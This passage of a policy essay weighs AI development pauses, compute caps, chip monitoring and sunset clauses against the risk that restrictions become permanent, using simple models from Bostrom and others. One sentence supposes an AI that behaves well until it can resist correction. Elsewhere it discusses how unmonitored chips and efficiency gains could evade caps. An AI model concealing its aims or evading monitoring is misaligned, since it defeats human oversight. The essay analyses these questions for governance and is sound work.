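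A simple calculation shows how much a restriction has to achieve. It is only an illustration, because nobody knows the right numbers. Let full, lasting freedom count as 1 and its complete loss as 0, and define:

- *p*₀: the chance that freedom survives without a restriction
- *p*₁: the chance that it survives if governments impose a restriction and later end it
- *q*: the chance that the restriction never ends, as before
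- *v*: how much freedom people have if it never ends
- *c*: the cost in freedom while a temporary restriction lasts

The restriction is worth imposing if

(1 − *q*)*p*₁ + *qv* − *c* > *p*₀.

This improves on the earlier comparison between *r* and *q* × *s*, which counted all the freedom that a permanent restriction takes away, even though people might have lost some of it to AI anyway.

The table uses a *c* of 0.01, which would be right for someone who looks 50 years ahead and expects a ten-year restriction to take away 5 percent of people's freedom while it lasts. *c* would be smaller for someone who looks further ahead.

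| *p*₀ | *q* | *v* | *p*₁ must exceed | Risk to freedom must fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | From 20% to 10% |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.01 (impossible) | No reduction is enough |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.94 | From 20% to 6% |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.64 | From 50% to 36% |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 | From 5% to 2% |

If a permanent restriction would leave no freedom, *q* must be below 1 − *p*₀ − *c* even for a delay that makes AI perfectly safe. That limit is 49 percent for someone who thinks freedom has a 50 percent chance without restrictions, and 4 percent for someone who thinks it has a 95 percent chance.

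The argument should persuade people who are pessimistic about unrestricted AI and fairly confident that governments will give up their new powers. Many defenders of free innovation believe the opposite on both points, so they can reject the argument while valuing freedom as much as its supporters do.

Two people who agree on how well a delay works can still disagree about whether a restriction is worthwhile if they start from different estimates of the risk. In the AI Futures Project's example, delay cuts the risk of losing control of AI from 75 to 40 percent. If that were the only way to lose freedom, *p*₀ would be 0.25 and *p*₁ would be 0.60, and the restriction would be worthwhile even with a 56 percent chance of never ending. If the risk were instead 5 percent and an equally effective delay cut it to about 2 percent, a restriction with more than about a 2 percent chance of becoming permanent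 would do more harm than good.

If *v* is large enough, a person can favor a restriction even if it never ends. Aguirre expects people to get nearly everything they want from Tool AI, so he might set *v* at 0.9. If he also set *p*₀ at 0.80, he should prefer even a restriction certain to be permanent to none. Belrose objects that a pause could hand the lead to careless developers. If it does, *p*₁ may be lower than *p*₀, and then even a promise to end the pause on time can't justify it.

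### Models of the best time to wait

A longer delay may raise *p*₁, but it also has greater downsides. Economists and philosophers have modeled when waiting stops being worthwhile, but none of the best-known models measures freedom.

Bostrom counts the remaining years of life of people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would stop aging and give them about 1,400. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching gives people more years on average as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. He compares launching to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

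He then lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. Let *x* be the risk of launching today, *d* the rate at which safety research reduces that risk, *m* the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), and *n* the death rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*d*) × ln[*x*(*m* + *d*)/(*m* − *n*)],

or no time at all if the formula gives a negative number. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the results. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, people should wait about 8 months when it starts at 20 percent and 9.4 years when it starts at 50 percent. If it starts at 5 percent, they shouldn't wait. When the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, waiting isn't worthwhile even from 50 percent, because too many people die in the meantime. When it falls by 90 percent a year, 1.7 years is enough.

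Bostrom agrees with Belrose that safety researchers need real systems to work on. He expects safety research to progress fastest in the first months after AGI is built but before it is released. In his more detailed model, the best course is therefore often to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years.

Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent under present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He leaves out future generations and notes that if they count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes human survival more likely. The result also depends on how long people would live without superintelligence. If doctors learned to slow aging by other means, people could wait much longer, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely this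 is.

In the economist Charles Jones's 2024 model, as Bostrom summarizes it, a planner decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. The number of years chosen depends heavily on how much people still gain from extra income as they get richer.

An example with made-up numbers shows why. Assume AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. The planner should stop the AI once a year of life is worth more than ten times annual consumption, because a 1 percent risk of death then outweighs a 10 percent gain in consumption. Suppose a year of life is worth six times annual consumption today. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's well-being, the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction. If each doubling adds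 only half as much as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a risk of about 4 percent.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) model how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology while people are still learning about its harms. In their model, a sector that has adopted the technology may be unable to go back if the harms prove serious. They find that adoption should usually be gradual and should speed up as experience shows that the technology is safe. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

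Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and that if it is, even limited use has a 20 percent chance of causing an accident each year. After five years of limited use without an accident, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to about 3.5 percent, and more sectors can adopt it. This favors limited use over a complete ban, because people learn much less about a technology they don't use. But the reasoning assumes that small accidents give a warning. An AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction would have the same accident-free record as a safe one.

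### What changes if freedom is what matters

In Bostrom's model, most of the harm from waiting comes from people dying. Their deaths matter just as much to someone who values freedom, but they don't prevent later generations from being free. The risk to long-run freedom is that something permanently ends it during the delay.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the danger of launching AGI with the background risks to civilization while people wait. Binder found that launching at a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept an even higher risk.

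Bostrom's formula also applies to freedom if *m* is the yearly chance of losing it permanently while people wait, and *n* is zero because freedom is secure after a successful transition. If the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 8 months when the model counts years of life. When it counts freedom instead, and wars, pandemics and similar disasters have a 0.1 percent chance each year of ending freedom permanently, the best wait is about 29 years.

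That answer omits the danger that the restriction becomes permanent. If this danger adds 1 percentage point to *m*, and a permanent restriction would leave no freedom, the best wait falls from 29 years to about 7. If *m* exceeds about 2.6 percent a year, the best wait is zero. For someone who values lasting freedom, governments' willingness to end the restriction therefore matters about as much as mortality does for Bostrom.

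The pause Bostrom prefers also looks riskier. In it, a leading developer would use up its lead testing a finished system before releasing it. The pause would end by itself when a competitor caught up, which makes *q* very small. But during those months one company, and perhaps one government, would have a superhuman system that nobody else had. Someone worried about a seizure of power would want outsiders to already control access to the system when the pause began.

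*x* has to include every way of losing freedom to AI, and alignment research addresses only some of them. Reducing the danger of dictatorship takes better institutions, which may improve much more slowly than technical methods. If the total risk fell by only 1 percent a year instead of 10, and the yearly danger of a permanent restriction stayed at 1 percentage point, the optimal delay under the formula would be zero.

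## Which restrictions would leave later freedom most intact

Even a small yearly chance that a restriction becomes permanent can cancel the benefit of delay, so the design of a restriction matters as much as its length. Proposals differ in what they forbid, who enforces them, how much monitoring they need and when they end. They also differ in what happens if nobody acts by the end date, which matters because legislatures and treaty bodies often fail to act.

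### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change the course of a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and firms depend on it that any change is slow and expensive. A city in 1900 could have planned for cars cheaply, but hardly anyone foresaw smog and traffic jams.

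Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, because decisions often turn out to be wrong. He had technologies in mind, but restrictions also become hard to correct as officials and firms come to depend on them.

Some people respond to the dilemma by trying to restrict AI now, while governments still can. Others want governments to build the ability to restrict AI and decide later whether to use it.

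### A halt with no end date

One of the strictest proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead other countries in halting development, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need advance approval, and smaller ones would not. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them heavily.

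Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so 10²⁴ would take them about two years. Using unmonitored chips to break the ban would therefore be very slow, but only while training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the largest unmonitored cluster could train it in about a week.

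The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances toward superintelligence. Governments would enforce this ban by gathering intelligence, interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. How many people they had to watch would depend on how broadly they defined dangerous research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, but about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences.

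An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could sabotage or bomb the facilities it was using.

Scher and colleagues want the halt to end once AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest possible conditions, such as alignment research having a years-long record of success, but leave the details open and give the treaty unlimited duration. The council would hold a review conference every three years, and the halt would continue unless all council members agreed to change it. Only emergency changes would lapse automatically. For example, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower a training limit immediately, but the old limit would return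 after 30 days unless the council approved the new one.

They acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to centralize chips, monitor training and track researchers. They argue that the current course is more dangerous, because a private company will probably build superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people will control it. They would limit abuse by dividing control among countries, defining each power narrowly and requiring transparency.

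On the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* adds that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. It also argues that an early ban would be less invasive than a later one, since in ten years a laptop might be enough to develop AI. The timing argument is stronger than the comparison with chemical weapons. A ban on those weapons leaves chemists free to study nearly all of chemistry, while Scher and colleagues concede that their research ban may have to cover a fairly broad range of AI research.

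Another page on the site, *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, argues that it can't, because researchers would eventually find much more efficient methods or somebody would evade the ban. The page also rejects permanence as a goal, because humanity's descendants deserve to explore the stars and become whatever they wish. It proposes using the time under the ban to make people far more intelligent through biotechnology, so that they can manage the transition to superintelligence. Vinge proposed a similar plan for intelligence amplification, but as an alternative to a ban. Making the end of the ban depend on human enhancement has a weakness, because governments may well decide to restrict enhancement too.

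### A limit that nobody promises to lift

Aguirre's plan to stop at Tool AI includes no promise to lift its restrictions later, so it does not depend on anyone keeping one. It rules out systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Enforcement would rely heavily on chips, which could, for example, report their location or connect only to approved machines.

An innovator might prefer Aguirre's permanent limit to a broad temporary pause. Suppose the limit takes away 10 percent of people's freedom, while the pause takes away 60 percent and has a 20 percent chance of never ending. In the long run, the pause takes away 12 percent on average. A narrow restriction can therefore leave more freedom than a broad one, even if only the broad one has an end date.

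The 10 percent figure is the weak point, because the permanent loss is much larger if tools can't do most of what general systems would have done. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects harsher trade-offs than Aguirre hopes for. He also doubts that anyone could sustain the effort permanently, and sees a focus on tools as a transitional stage.

### Building the ability to restrain AI first

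In his 2026 essay, Carlsmith argues for "building the brakes", or giving people the option to slow AI development if they get stronger evidence that safety requires it. He thinks a few years of restraint is much more realistic than a halt of several decades. By one estimate he cites, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leaders paused and that rate continued, a project with a tenth of their computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Efficiency gains would probably slow during a pause, but he considers bans on research much harder to verify than limits on chips, and he finds the surveillance they would require frightening.

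He also argues that cooperation between countries may be less fragile than it looks. In his example, a country expects a 50 percent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, the country has good reason to race too. But if the rival is waiting, racing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 percent, so the country may prefer to wait even if nobody forces it to. A government that doesn't believe in the danger would race anyway, but an agreement among governments that do might need less policing than Vinge's argument about competition implies.

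Carlsmith, who pays unusual attention to how development would resume, favors a series of checkpoints over one long pause. Before each new stage, a developer would have to convince an independent regulator that the next system is safe enough. Within one country, this could work much like aircraft regulation, where the regulator certifies planes but doesn't build them. It is harder between rival countries, because an inspector who reviews an American company's evidence might pass its methods to China. Countries could share their secrets, but the leader would lose its advantage. They could also combine their work in a single project, but that would concentrate power in the hands of whoever ran it and could endanger the freedom the checkpoints were meant to restore.

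He also warns against exit conditions that require near-proof of safety. By his rough estimate, further delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of losing control by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, since other dangers continue during the delay. That suggests ending a restriction when another year no longer adds enough safety, even if some risk remains. This condition is easier to meet than proof, but officials would have to estimate a rate that nobody can yet measure.

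Governments could lose the option that Carlsmith wants to keep. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, who helped draft MIRI's treaty, lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder. (He is not Matthew Barnett, who worries that a pause might never end.) He considers only four reversible, including the growth of AI companies' political influence. He thinks six, such as the spread of chips to owners nobody is tracking, would be difficult to reverse, and five, such as the invention of more efficient training methods, would be almost impossible to reverse.

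He also considers the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Training a leading model may take 10,000 chips or more, but running it takes only a few. The finished model may fit in about a terabyte of storage, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Governments would then have to monitor both the large clusters that could train the model and the small ones that could run it. A government that acts too late may therefore need much more surveillance than one that acts early, so defenders of freedom have good reason to consider acting before the danger is certain.

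Barnett's recommendations would let AI development continue. He wants governments to track existing chips, require new ones to report their location in order to work, and keep chip manufacturing concentrated in few countries. His recommendations would also steer small buyers toward renting computing power instead of owning chips. He describes the costs as relatively small, but an inventor who rents can lose access whenever the owner or the government decides to cut it off. Barnett gives these measures no end date, so they could remain after the danger has passed, even if no government orders a halt.

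The legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, also want governments to prepare, but they are much more worried about premature rules. They want governments to avoid overregulating for now and to spend an almost unlimited amount on learning to regulate well. Companies would report on their most capable models, the law would protect employees who reveal serious dangers, and agencies would hire experts and test new systems. Winter and Bullock reject both a treaty against frontier AI and a licensing system that approves only systems already proven safe.

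Winter and Bullock argue that early rules become outdated and are hard to change. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for a leading system. Winter and Bullock would let agencies update the definition of which models a law covers, and they favor rules that take effect only if a specified danger appears. They don't include wider emergency powers in their proposals because they take the danger of government abuse seriously. As an example of such abuse, they cite a dispute in which the US government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for its position in contract talks.

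Winter and Bullock disagree with Barnett mainly about how much warning governments will get. If danger becomes visible in time, a prepared government can wait and impose a narrower restriction. Barnett thinks there may be no clear sign before the point of no return, so even a well-staffed agency could miss its chance to act. Winter and Bullock partly accept this, since they say governments need years to build capacity and can't wait for unmistakable evidence before starting.

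Some preparations would restrict nobody. Edward Rubin, in *Beneficial Precaution*, recommends measures that would soften the effects of a singularity and still bring benefits, or do little harm, if one never comes. He suggests job retraining, more money for the arts, and schools that prepare people for leisure as well as work. He fears that without them, mass unemployment and inequality would destroy democracy. These measures might help prevent that loss of freedom, but they would do little about a system that escapes human control.

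### What governments and companies supported in 2026

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, and promised research on the systems that a credible pause would need. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of internet policy scholars, replied that the case for a pause still rested on weak premises. It disputed the claim that self-improving AI systems will become autonomous and all-powerful, and pointed out that three years after the 2023 call for a pause, humans still exist and American unemployment is only 4.3 percent.

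Those facts are weak evidence, because most people who fear superintelligence don't think anyone has built it yet. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work later that summer. The group's objection about enforcement is stronger. Like Matthew Barnett, the group expects a pause would either fail, because nobody could force a powerful country to comply, or require systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide. Peter Barnett would answer that chips are still concentrated enough to monitor without such measures, but he admits this may not last.

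The Internet Governance Project is more worried that governments will treat AI as a weapon. Two days before Anthropic's post, the Trump administration issued an order setting up voluntary government reviews of the most capable models for up to 30 days before developers release them to other trusted partners. Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review and rules like those for medicines. The group accepts that such models create cybersecurity risks but warns that national security claims tend to favor the state over individuals and innovators, as they did when the government classified encryption as a weapon.

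In his September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for an extra year or two, a far shorter delay than MIRI wants. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, the industry coordinate its pace, and governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. A few days later, Gizmodo reported, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

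These measures are closer to what Winter and Bullock want than to a halt. They leave developers almost entirely free, but they barely delay development and offer little protection to someone who fears an imminent and permanent loss of freedom.

### Making expiry the default

The five proposals differ greatly in how much they restrict, but in each, the restrictions or new government powers continue unless someone ends them.

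| Proposal | Forbids | Enforcement and monitoring | Exit condition | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations and research toward superintelligence | US and China; inspections of chips and interviews with researchers | Safe development, with details left open | The halt continues |
| Aguirre | AI that is general, autonomous and highly capable | Governments, largely through chips | None promised | The limit continues |
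| Carlsmith | Each new stage until it is safe enough | Regulators at home, and some international system | Evidence about the next stage | Development stays at the current stage |
| Peter Barnett | Little for now | Governments track chips and AI capabilities | None given | The tracking continues |
| Winter and Bullock | Little for now | Company reports, audits and government tests | None given | Development and reporting continue |

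A sunset clause reverses this default. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. But a renewal vote can make a temporary measure permanent. Congress put expiry dates on 16 of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

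A sunset clause therefore moves the problem to the renewal vote, but it also means that supporters of the restriction have to win that vote, rather than its opponents. Suppose the United States and China each have an independent 50 percent chance of wanting to end the halt at each review of MIRI's treaty. Under the draft, both have to agree to end the halt, so it has about a 42 percent chance of surviving three reviews. If it expired unless both agreed to renew it, the chance would be less than 2 percent. Adding members to the council would make the halt harder to end under the draft's rule and harder to renew under a sunset clause.

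The default outcome, which needs no vote, has a large advantage where lawmakers pass few laws. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in the United States in 2023. Lawmakers can still weaken the protection an expiry date gives by attaching a renewal to a budget bill that nobody wants to defeat.

If a treaty expires automatically unless both superpowers renew it, the less cautious government decides how long the halt lasts, and it may end while AI is still dangerous. Companies and armies that know the expiry date can also stockpile chips in advance. To avoid a sudden jump, the law could raise the training limit every six months on a published schedule and require a vote to stop an increase rather than to allow one. Carlsmith mentions sunset clauses as one way to prevent international institutions from entrenching themselves, but he doesn't say who should be able to renew them.

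A narrow cap on the largest training runs could also loosen without a vote. If the law fixes the cap at a number of operations and research stays legal, developers will learn to do more with the same number. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would, after a little over four years, allow systems that would take 10²⁶ operations today. Inventors would regain some of what they had lost, less suddenly than at the end of a complete pause. But the cap would loosen at the same speed whether or not researchers had learned to make AI safe. If regulators thought the cap too loose, they would want to lower it, and the power to do so could make the restriction permanent.

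Lawmakers could limit that power by using MIRI's 30-day rule more widely. An agency could lower the cap in an emergency, but the old cap would return unless the legislature approved the change. This process would be slower than the one under the flexible agency that Winter and Bullock prefer, and the delay could matter if the danger were growing quickly. The rule would also leave elected lawmakers responsible for any lasting loss of freedom.

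Of these designs, the safest for later freedom is probably a cap on the largest training runs, enforced by inspectors at data centers and set to expire unless all the leading powers renew it. It would restrict few people directly and would not require governments to track researchers. But it is weaker than MIRI's treaty, because better methods would gradually let developers build dangerous systems below the cap. Someone who thinks superintelligence is very likely to be fatal could reasonably accept more monitoring, and a higher chance that the restrictions become permanent, in return for a longer delay.

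The monitoring needs its own expiry date. If the cap lapsed but every chip still had to report its location to work, a later government could quickly restore the restriction or use the same controls for another purpose. The law would have to require that the controls be switched off and the records destroyed when the cap ended, and inspectors from several countries would have to confirm that this had happened. Barnett wants location reporting that nobody can disable, because otherwise a government could not trust it. To let the monitoring expire without losing that trust, engineers would have to design chips that can be released from monitoring only by several governments acting together.
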